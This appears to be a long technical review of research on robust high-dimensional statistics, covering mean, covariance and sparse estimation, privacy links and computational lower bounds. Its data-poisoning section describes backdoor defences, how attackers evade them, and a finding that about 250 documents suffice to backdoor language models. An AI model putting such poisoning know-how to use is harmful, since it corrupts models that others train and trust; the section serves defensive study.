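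Regression is harder when the covariance Σ of x is unknown and some directions vary much more than others. Let κ be the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. If Σ is scaled so that its largest variance is 1, the gradient can be as small as ‖w − β‖/κ, while a robust estimate of it may be off by √ε‖w − β‖. The error can therefore exceed the gradient unless ε is below about 1/κ², or one in 10,000 when κ = 100. Measuring errors relative to Σ relaxes the condition to 1/κ, but *Robust Regression Revisited* (2021) needed a number of samples quadratic in d to do this. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number to about d/ε⁴ for Gaussian x, with an error of order √(εκ). With about d²/ε² samples, slower polynomial-time algorithms reach an error of order ε log(1/ε) for any κ.

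When x is a spherical Gaussian, regression reduces to mean estimation more directly, because the mean of x among data points with a given y is proportional to β. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination*, select points according to y and robustly estimate the mean of their x values. They were the first to reach the optimal error of order ε in polynomial time under Huber contamination.

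### Covariance

The covariance matrix of a distribution with mean zero is the mean of XXᵀ. If the mean is not zero, one can take differences between pairs of samples, which doubles both the covariance and the share of outliers. However, robustly estimating the mean of XXᵀ requires a bound on the variance of XXᵀ, and that variance depends on the unknown covariance Σ.

For a Gaussian X with covariance Σ, any upper bound on Σ also gives an upper bound on the variance of XXᵀ. The survey's algorithm uses this to improve a crude bound step by step. It starts with twice the sample covariance of a large sample, which is an upper bound because outliers can inflate the sample covariance but hardly reduce it. It then rescales the data by the current bound, robustly estimates the mean of XXᵀ, and obtains a new bound that exceeds Σ by about √ε times the old bound. With ε = 0.01 and constants ignored,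 a bound 100 times too large in some direction falls to 11 times the true value, then 2.1, 1.21 and 1.12.

This procedure stops improving at an error of about √ε, where the error is the Frobenius norm (the root of the summed squares of the entries) of Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2) − I and Σ̂ is the estimate. To reduce the error further, the algorithm uses the exponentially decaying tails of the entries of XXᵀ, which are quadratic polynomials in Gaussian variables. If the current error is δ, one more robust estimate reduces it to about √(εδ) + ε log(1/ε), and repetition brings it down to ε log(1/ε). Up to a constant, this error bounds the total variation distance between two Gaussians with covariances Σ and Σ̂ and the same mean, so estimating the mean afterwards gives the whole distribution to within O(ε log(1/ε)). For other distributions with suitably bounded fourth moments, the first stage alone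 gives an error of about √ε.

This approach needs many samples because XXᵀ has d² entries. Diakonikolas and Kane named no specific open problem for this task, but later work reduced the number of samples needed when outliers are rare. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that estimates the variance in every direction to within 10%, a weaker goal than a small Frobenius error. Earlier efficient algorithms needed about εd² samples for this, and the new one needs slightly more than ε²d² + d. At d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the number of samples falls from roughly a million to 20,000, ignoring constants and the small extra powers of d that keep the running time polynomial.

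### Sparse means

Sometimes only k of the mean's d coordinates are non-zero, and their positions are unknown. With clean Gaussian data, it is enough to average about k log(d/k)/ε² samples and keep the k entries largest in magnitude. With outliers, an algorithm has to check the variance only along k-sparse directions, those with at most k non-zero coordinates. The same number of samples would be enough for this check, but finding the k-sparse direction of largest variance, known as sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), is computationally hard.

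Balakrishnan, Du, Li and Singh avoided the hard search in 2017 with a convex relaxation. The variance along a unit vector v is the sum of the entrywise products of Σ̂ and vvᵀ, where Σ̂ is now the sample covariance. They replaced vvᵀ with any positive semidefinite matrix H that has trace 1 and entries whose absolute values sum to at most k. These matrices include vvᵀ for every k-sparse unit vector v, so if no H gives a large sum, no k-sparse direction has a large variance.

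The larger set of candidates requires more data. Every entry of Σ̂ must be accurate to about ε/k to avoid false alarms on clean samples, because H can weight the errors in these entries by a total of up to k. This takes about k² log d/ε² samples. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, and leaving out the common factor 1/ε², the clean problem needs about 70 samples, the relaxation about 920, and ordinary robust mean estimation 10,000. There is evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid the factor k².

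In 2019, Diakonikolas, Kane and three co-authors replaced the relaxation with a much faster filter. It uses roughly the k² largest entries of Σ̂ − I to build a quadratic polynomial that separates outliers from inliers. But computing all of Σ̂ takes time proportional to d². Pensia's *A Sub-Quadratic Time Algorithm for Robust Sparse Mean Estimation* (2024) avoids this by finding strongly correlated pairs of coordinates without checking every pair. The running time grows as d^(1.62 + 3/q) for a whole number q, and the number of samples as (k/ε)^(2q) log d. At q = 10, the power of d is 1.92 but the sample bound contains (k/ε)²⁰, so the gain is theoretical for now. Pensia left open whether an algorithm can run in nearly linear time.

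### When most of the data are outliers

In list-decodable learning, inliers make up only a share α of the data, with α below one half, so no algorithm can reliably estimate the mean with a single answer. If α is 10%, an adversary can arrange the data in ten equally large Gaussian clusters, any of which could be the inliers. The algorithm therefore returns a list of about 1/α candidates and guarantees only that at least one is close to the true mean.

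Low variance is still a certificate, though a weaker one. If a set has variance at most s in every direction and inliers make up at least α/2 of it, then the mean of those inliers is at most √(2s/α) from the mean of the set, because a larger gap alone would push the variance above s.

The filter has to change because it normally removes points far from a rough estimate of the mean, and no such estimate exists here. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a multi-filter, which they had introduced with Alistair Stewart in 2018. When a set has too much variance in some direction, the algorithm projects the points onto that direction. If nearly all the points lie in a short interval, the true mean almost certainly lies there too, and the algorithm removes points far outside it. Otherwise it picks a position x and splits the set into two overlapping subsets, one with the points above x − 10√log(1/α) and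 the other with the points below x + 10√log(1/α). Whichever side of x the true mean is on, one of the subsets keeps almost all the inliers.

To limit the number of subsets, the algorithm splits a set only if the squared sizes of the two parts add up to no more than the squared size of the original. It may split 1,000 points into overlapping sets of 700 and 600, but not 800 and 700. At most 4/α² sets can then be large enough to matter, and a final step merges their means into about 1/α candidates.

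At α = 0.1, the error √(log(1/α)/α) is about 4.8 before constants, while the optimum for a Gaussian, √log(1/α), is about 1.5. Algorithms that use higher moments come closer to the optimum but take longer. In 2022, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues published a faster version of the multi-filter for distributions with bounded covariance. Its running time is almost linear in the size of the data.

### Speed

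Reading or averaging n points in d dimensions takes time nd. One round of the ordinary filter takes only slightly longer, but it removes outliers along a single direction. An adversary who spreads outliers over many orthogonal directions can force about d rounds, which take about nd² time in total. With 160,000 points in 400 dimensions, nd is 64 million basic operations and nd² is about 26 billion.

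In 2018, Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge gave the first nearly linear algorithm, which uses convex programming and runs in time of about nd multiplied by a power of 1/ε. In 2019, Depersin and Lecué removed the power of 1/ε with a preprocessing step, and Dong, Hopkins and Li independently reached about nd with a version of filtering. All three algorithms handle many directions at once, so the number of rounds grows only with powers of log(d/ε).

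A later, simpler method multiplies a random vector by a high power of Σ̂ − I, which yields a random mixture of the directions with the most excess variance. The adversary cannot place outliers orthogonal to this mixture because the algorithm draws the random vector only after the outliers are in place.

Diakonikolas and Kane asked whether robust estimators could be as efficient as ordinary ones. The fast algorithms of 2019 came close for Gaussian means, but their error was ε√log(1/ε), above the lower bound of ε. In 2023, Diakonikolas and colleagues reached an error of ε under Huber contamination, with about d/ε² samples and almost linear time. Their algorithm filters along many random directions at once and sets aside a few dominant ones, where a slower, more exact method is practical. Under strong contamination, the factor √log(1/ε) appears unavoidable for efficient algorithms.

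### Privacy

The survey's closing list of directions includes connections to privacy. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one person's record changes the probability of each output by at most a factor e^p, where a smaller p means more privacy. Kamath treats this as another form of robustness, since in both settings a few records must not influence the result much.

Hopkins, Kamath, Majid and Narayanan made the link between robustness and privacy precise in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2023). Their method scores each candidate answer by the smallest number of records that must change before a robust estimator returns it. It then draws an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−p·score/2). Changing one record moves every score by at most 1, which makes the procedure private. If the estimator tolerates a fraction ε of outliers, every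 answer far from the truth has a score above εn and is exponentially unlikely. The number of wrong answers grows exponentially with d, so the method needs about d/(pε) records, up to logarithmic factors. Computing the scores is generally intractable, but some problems have efficient relaxations.

Georgiev and Hopkins proved a converse in 2022. Changing εn records multiplies the probability that a private algorithm gives a bad answer by at most e^(pεn). If that probability is far smaller than e^(−pεn) on clean data, the algorithm remains accurate with an ε fraction of outliers.

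These reductions changed which values of ε researchers care about. According to Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, designing the best efficient private estimators requires understanding contamination levels ε that shrink as a small power of 1/d. This was one reason they studied covariance estimation with rare outliers.

### Data poisoning

The survey also names safe machine learning as a direction and cites two early defences against data poisoning: Sever, and a method by Tran, Li and Madry (2018) for detecting backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. The latter method computes the top singular vector of a neural network's internal representations of the training examples and removes examples that lie far out along it.

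Such defences work if the poisoned examples stand out as a group. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023), Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker who plans for such a defence can keep the poisoned examples from standing out and so evade it. This does not contradict the theorems on filtering, which guarantee an accurate mean or a small gradient but not the detection of every outlier.

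The difference matters more for large language models. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest but were not noticeably better protected. The poisoned text made up about 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

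A guarantee in terms of ε, the corrupted share of the data, suits an attacker who controls a fixed share. If an attack's success depends instead on the number of poisoned documents, the share it needs approaches zero as training sets grow, and a tolerance of even 0.1% would cover far more poisoned documents than the attack requires. But the attack can succeed even when the guarantee holds. With ε at 0.00016%, √ε is about 0.001, so a robust optimizer could keep the average loss on clean data almost unchanged, and a backdoor barely affects that average because clean data hardly ever contain the trigger. More data may even make the poison harder to detect by its variance, because a fixed number of outliers at a fixed distance adds variance proportional to 1/n, while the chance variation in a clean sample of n points in d dimensions shrinks only as √(d/n).

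Nobody knows ε for data collected from the internet. Efficient algorithms can estimate a Gaussian mean with optimal error without knowing ε, but it is much harder to state how accurate the estimate is. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies regions that contain the true mean with high probability under any Huber contamination of up to 5%. Even if the data are clean, the diameter of the best such region shrinks only as 1/√log(n/d) for n samples in d dimensions. With a million samples per dimension, this is about 0.27, ignoring constant factors, while the error of the estimate is about 0.001.

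## Evidence that some accuracy is out of reach for efficient algorithms

For a spherical Gaussian under strong contamination, the smallest error any estimator can guarantee is of order ε, but the filter only guarantees ε√log(1/ε). An estimator that searches exponentially many directions avoids the extra factor of √log(1/ε). The factor may therefore be a computational barrier, meaning a limit only on algorithms that run in polynomial time.

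As evidence that some accuracy is out of reach for efficient algorithms, researchers prove either that broad families of algorithms fail to reach it, or that any algorithm reaching it efficiently could also be used to efficiently solve some other problem that looks hard. Nobody has proved that every efficient algorithm fails, and such a proof would imply that P ≠ NP.

### Statistical query algorithms

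A statistical query (SQ) algorithm gets information about a distribution through queries instead of individual samples. In each query, it chooses a function f with values between −1 and 1 and an accuracy τ, and receives a number within τ of the average of f over the distribution. It can choose the next function based on the answer. Averaging f over about 1/τ² samples gives the same accuracy, so τ is a proxy for the amount of data, and the number of queries is a proxy for the running time.

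Most known statistical methods, including the filter, fit this description. An SQ version of the filter queries the entries of the covariance matrix, computes the top eigenvector, queries the distribution of the data along it and picks a cutoff. It then multiplies every later f by a function that is 0 at the points the filter would have deleted. Lower bounds for SQ algorithms are attractive as evidence because they need no unproved assumption.

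Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, constructed a problem that no efficient algorithm of this type can solve. Let A be a distribution on the line whose first m moments (the averages of x, x², …, x^m) equal those of a standard Gaussian. For a unit vector v in d dimensions, let P_v be the distribution that follows A along v and a standard Gaussian in every perpendicular direction. The task is to find v, which is hard for three reasons.

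1. Every polynomial of degree at most m has the same average under P_v as under a standard Gaussian, whatever v is. An algorithm that works with moments has to go up to degree m + 1, where there are about d^(m+1) of them to estimate.
2. Along a unit vector u other than v, the data look like ta + √(1 − t²)g, where t = u·v, a comes from A and g is Gaussian. The Gaussian part smooths out the peculiarities of A, and the difference from a pure Gaussian shrinks to order t^(m+1). In 400 dimensions, a random u has t of about 0.05, so with m = 3 the difference is around six in a million.
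3. The space has room for exponentially many directions that are almost perpendicular to one another, and the corresponding distributions P_v are almost uncorrelated. One query of limited accuracy can rule out only a tiny share of them.

An SQ algorithm therefore needs either queries of accuracy d^(−Ω(m)), where Ω(m) means at least a constant times m, or a number of queries exponential in a power of d. The threshold is about d^((m+1)/2) samples, although a number proportional to d contains enough information to find v. At d = 400, the threshold is 160,000 samples for m = 3 and 64 million for m = 5.

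### Disguising a shifted mean

Suppose an adversary can corrupt a Gaussian with mean δv so that it becomes P_v for some A with many matching moments. An estimate of the mean with error well below δ would then reveal v, but no efficient SQ algorithm can find v. Efficient SQ algorithms therefore cannot achieve error well below the largest δ for which this corruption is possible.

Matching only the mean and the variance is enough to show where the logarithm comes from. Let ε be 0.05 and let the true mean along v be 0.219. The adversary replaces the 5% of inliers furthest out in the direction of v with outliers at −2.09 along v. The corrupted data now have mean 0 and variance 1 along v, like a standard Gaussian. Under Huber contamination, where the adversary can only add points, the largest shift it can disguise in this way is ε/√(1 − ε), or 0.051. Outliers far enough away to cancel a larger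 shift would raise the variance above 1, and the adversary could not lower it by deleting extreme inliers. The extra factor arises because those inliers lie about √log(1/ε) standard deviations out.

To match more moments, Diakonikolas and colleagues start from a Gaussian with mean ε and change the central part of its density by adding a degree-m polynomial that makes the first m moments equal those of the standard Gaussian. They prove that this change moves much less than ε of the probability if m is at most of order log^(1/4)(1/ε). An SQ algorithm with error of order ε therefore needs either exponentially many queries or queries accurate to within d^(−Ω(log^(1/4)(1/ε))). Similar bounds hold for any error smaller than ε√log(1/ε) by a factor of a fixed power of log(1/ε).

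The barrier rises very slowly as ε shrinks, since log^(1/4)(1/ε) is 1.3 at 5% contamination and only 1.9 at one part in a million. The theorem therefore describes a trend and gives little guidance about any particular dataset. The paper also contains an algorithm that filters on higher moments and reaches an error of order ε in time d^(O(√log(1/ε))), so reaching this error does not require exponential time.

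The same construction gives several other bounds.

| Task, for Gaussian data | Possible in principle | Limit for efficient SQ algorithms | Limit also holds under Huber contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | error ε | error ε√log(1/ε) | no |
| Covariance | error ε | error ε log(1/ε) | no |
| Mean with k non-zero coordinates, to constant error | about k log d samples | about k² samples | yes |
| Variance in every direction, to within a factor of 2 | about d samples | about d² samples | yes |

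The upper two limits disappear under Huber contamination because they depend on the adversary's ability to delete samples. For the mean, Diakonikolas and Kane cite a polynomial-time algorithm from 2018 with error of order ε, and a faster successor followed in 2023. For the covariance, an algorithm achieves error of order ε in time polynomial in d but slightly more than polynomial in 1/ε.

The lower two limits concern the amount of data, and they hold even if the adversary can only add points. With clean data, a sparse mean is visible in the averages of individual coordinates. An adversary can cancel those averages with outliers on the opposite side, leaving only excess variance along v. If v has k equal non-zero coordinates, the excess adds entries of about 1/k to the covariance matrix, and estimating an entry that accurately takes about k² samples. The algorithms for sparse means use this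 many samples, up to logarithmic factors.

Hidden directions can even produce limits that hold for every algorithm. With clean data, testing whether a d-dimensional Gaussian's mean is zero or at least some fixed distance from zero takes about √d samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if the fraction of outliers is even one hundredth of that distance, the test needs about d samples, as many as estimating the mean. At d = 10,000, the number of samples needed rises from about 100 to about 10,000, ignoring constants.

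### Do the bounds hold for other algorithms?

An SQ lower bound does not rule out a better algorithm outside the SQ family. One important family of such algorithms uses sums of squares. These algorithms try to prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squared polynomials. Limiting the degree of the proof keeps the search manageable.

Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2024), in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, proved that the sum-of-squares method does not help find the hidden direction. If A matches the first k − 1 Gaussian moments and meets some mild conditions, then with noticeably fewer than d^(k/2) samples, sum-of-squares proofs of degree up to roughly √log d cannot distinguish the data from a Gaussian. Searching for proofs of that degree takes more than polynomial time. The bound is essentially tight, because a simple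 spectral method succeeds with about d^(k/2) samples. The result also implies lower bounds for robust mean and covariance estimation.

A year later, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues studied tests that compare a low-degree polynomial of the whole dataset with a threshold (*PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, 2025). Earlier bounds covered only polynomials whose average changes by much more than their standard deviation, a condition that is sufficient for a good test but not necessary. The new theorem removes that restriction. With m matching moments and noticeably fewer than d^(m/4) samples, a useful polynomial must have a degree that grows as a power of d.

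For certain distributions A, the same paper gives a polynomial test of degree about log d that works with roughly d^(m/4) samples, whereas SQ bounds suggest that about d^(m/2) are necessary. For m = 8 and d = 400, that is 160,000 samples instead of 26 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. Evaluating a general polynomial of this degree takes slightly more than polynomial time, so the test casts some doubt on the SQ prediction but does not clearly refute it.

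The statistical query (SQ) model fails more clearly on tensor principal component analysis, the search for a direction hidden in a noisy array with three or more indices. Dudeja and Hsu proved in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Tensor PCA* (2021) that SQ algorithms need more samples for this problem than some known polynomial-time methods do.

Lattice methods beat the bounds by a wider margin. If A takes only discrete values, the samples can satisfy exact integer relations that depend on v. The LLL algorithm, a standard tool for finding short vectors in lattices, can find these relations in polynomial time. It needs only a number of samples proportional to d, however many moments match. But a little noise in A destroys the relations, and the method fails completely. The distributions that disguise a shifted mean are smooth, so lattice methods do not overcome the barrier for robust estimation.

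The evidence for that barrier is therefore good but incomplete. It would be stronger with a reduction showing that any efficient algorithm that overcame the barrier would also break a trusted cryptographic assumption. Such reductions exist when A is essentially a mixture of Gaussians, but Diakonikolas and colleagues knew of none for the distributions that matter in robust statistics.

### Using higher moments

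For data with bounded fourth moments, the gap between the best possible error and the filter's error is much larger than a logarithmic factor. The best possible error is of order ε^(3/4), but the filter only achieves order √ε unless the covariance of the clean data is known.

To see why, suppose that the filter uses only the fact that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, and that the true variance along v is 0.5. With ε = 0.001, the adversary can place its outliers about 22 from the mean along v. They raise the variance by 0.5 to 1, so the filter doesn't detect them. They also shift the mean by 0.022, about four times the floor of 0.0056 (ignoring constants).

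These outliers could be detected from the fourth moment, because they raise the average of (v·x)⁴ by about 250, whereas a Gaussian with variance 1 has a fourth moment of 3. An algorithm that could check fourth moments in every direction would reduce the error to the floor. An algorithm can find the direction with the largest variance by computing an eigenvector, but no comparably easy method exists for the fourth moment.

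Sum-of-squares proofs can avoid this difficulty. A distribution has certifiable fourth moments if, for some constant C, the polynomial C‖v‖⁴ − E[(v·(X − μ))⁴] is a sum of squares of polynomials in v. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so this one identity bounds the fourth moment in every direction. For example, (a² + b²)² − a⁴ − b⁴ = (√2·ab)², which proves that a⁴ + b⁴ never exceeds (a² + b²)². Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices, can find such identities efficiently.

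The robust estimator searches for a large subset of the data together with a proof that its moments are bounded. If the clean distribution has certifiable moments, the inliers are one solution, and any other solution has a mean close to theirs. With certifiable moments up to order t, the error is of order ε^(1−1/t). Hopkins and Li, and independently Kothari, Steinhardt and Steurer, developed this method in 2018. At that time, researchers had proved certifiability only for certain structured families, such as distributions with independent coordinates or rotational symmetry.

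### When checking moments is hard

In *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019), Hopkins and Li gave evidence that the method cannot cover all distributions with bounded moments. They showed that if the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis is true, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a distribution with many bounded moments from one whose fourth moment is very large in some direction.

The hypothesis concerns graphs in which every vertex has the same number of edges. It states that, for a sufficiently small share of the vertices, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs where some set of that size has nearly all its edges inside it from graphs where every set of that size has nearly all its edges leaving it.

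Listing each vertex's entries in a graph's top eigenvectors turns the vertices into data points. A set of vertices whose edges stay inside it then corresponds to a direction in which the set's points lie far from zero and all the others lie near zero. If the set contains 1% of the vertices and the variance in that direction is 1, the fourth moment is about 100. Checking fourth moments would therefore detect such sets. Barak and colleagues found this connection between graphs and moments in 2012, and Hopkins and Li adapted it to robust statistics.

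Their result rules out a general-purpose check on moments, but a good estimator may not need one, so Diakonikolas and Kane call the evidence "hardly definitive". For Gaussian data, for example, certifying that no small subset can move the mean much appears to be harder than estimating the mean robustly.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of a closely related statement, the Unique Games Conjecture. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all constraints can hold together from games in which almost none can. An internal OpenAI model produced the proof, which comes with a certificate in the proof-checking language Lean. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that no human seemed to have understood the argument a day after its release. The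 argument uses an unfamiliar, recursively built code.

The Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture, but nobody had shown the converse. So the proof of the conjecture does not by itself make Hopkins and Li's 2019 result unconditional. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the same release, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none has the hypothesis in its title, so the result probably still depends on an unproved assumption.

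### Sub-Gaussian data

Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024) proved in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* that every sub-Gaussian distribution has certifiable moments. Specifically, there is a universal constant C such that the polynomial (Cm)^(m/2)‖v‖^m − E[(v·X)^m] is a sum of squares for every even m and every sub-Gaussian X with mean zero, scaled to have tails like a standard Gaussian's. Many experts had concluded that some sub-Gaussian distributions must lack certifiable fourth moments, because Hopkins and Li's hard distributions lack them and can have moments as small as a sub-Gaussian's up to any fixed order.

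The two results are compatible because a sub-Gaussian distribution has bounded moments of every order, while the hard distributions have bounded moments only up to a fixed order as the dimension grows. The new theorem requires bounds on moments up to an order slightly above the dimension d. In 400 dimensions, that order is above 400, whereas the problem began with fourth moments.

The proof shows that the sums of squares exist without writing them down. If one did not exist, some "pseudoexpectation", an assignment of numbers to polynomials that imitates an average, would violate the moment bound. Diakonikolas and colleagues rewrite the largest possible violation as a quantity that is linear in the samples. They then apply Michel Talagrand's theorem that the largest value of a family of linear functions is, on average, at most a constant factor greater for sub-Gaussian data than for Gaussian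 data. Researchers already knew that Gaussians have certifiable moments, so no large violation can occur.

Polynomial-time algorithms can therefore estimate the mean of any sub-Gaussian distribution with error of order ε^(1−1/t) for any fixed t, even if the covariance is unknown. The best earlier guarantee was √ε. When most of the data are outliers and only a fraction α are inliers, the theorem reduces the error from about α^(−1/2) to about α^(−1/t). For α = 0.1 and t = 4, this is a drop from 3.2 to 1.8, ignoring constant factors.

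The algorithm needs a sample size polynomial in d^t, and its running time is larger still, although a sample size proportional to d would be enough in principle. SQ lower bounds indicate that efficient algorithms need d^(Ω(t)) samples, and lower bounds for sum-of-squares algorithms support this. Diakonikolas and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could reach error ε^(3/4) with about d² samples and in nearly linear time, without solving a large convex program.

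Subexponential distributions can have heavier tails, which may fall only as fast as e^(−x), and in 2024 nobody knew whether even their fourth moments are always certifiable. The new theorem does not apply to distributions assumed only to have bounded fourth moments, and √ε remains the best general guarantee for them.

### The k-partite planted clique

The survey names one more open problem about hardness. In the ordinary planted clique problem, someone draws a random graph on n vertices, connecting each pair with probability one half, and may then pick k vertices and connect them all to one another. The task is to tell whether the graph contains such a planted clique. With unlimited time, an algorithm can do this once k is somewhat above 2 log₂ n, but the known efficient algorithms need k to be of order √n. For 10,000 vertices, 2 log₂ n is about 27 and √n is 100.

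In the k-partite version, the vertices come in k known groups of equal size, and the clique contains exactly one vertex from each. Brennan and Bresler introduced it in 2019 and reduced it to robust sparse mean estimation. If the k-partite problem is as hard as the ordinary one appears to be, every efficient algorithm needs the k² samples in the table above. But knowing the groups provides some information about the clique, which might make it easier to find. Diakonikolas and Kane therefore asked for compelling evidence that the k-partite problem is hard, such as a sum-of-squares lower bound.

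In *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (2020), Brennan and Bresler studied a general family of planted clique problems that leak a little information about the clique's position, including the k-partite version. They gave evidence from SQ algorithms and low-degree polynomials that such leaks do not help efficient algorithms when the clique is smaller than the usual threshold of about √n. They also extended the reductions to other tasks, including robust sparse regression.

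There has been a sum-of-squares lower bound for ordinary planted clique since 2016, but there still seems to be none for the k-partite version. The 2024 bound for hidden directions does not fill this gap, because its listed applications do not include sparse mean estimation.
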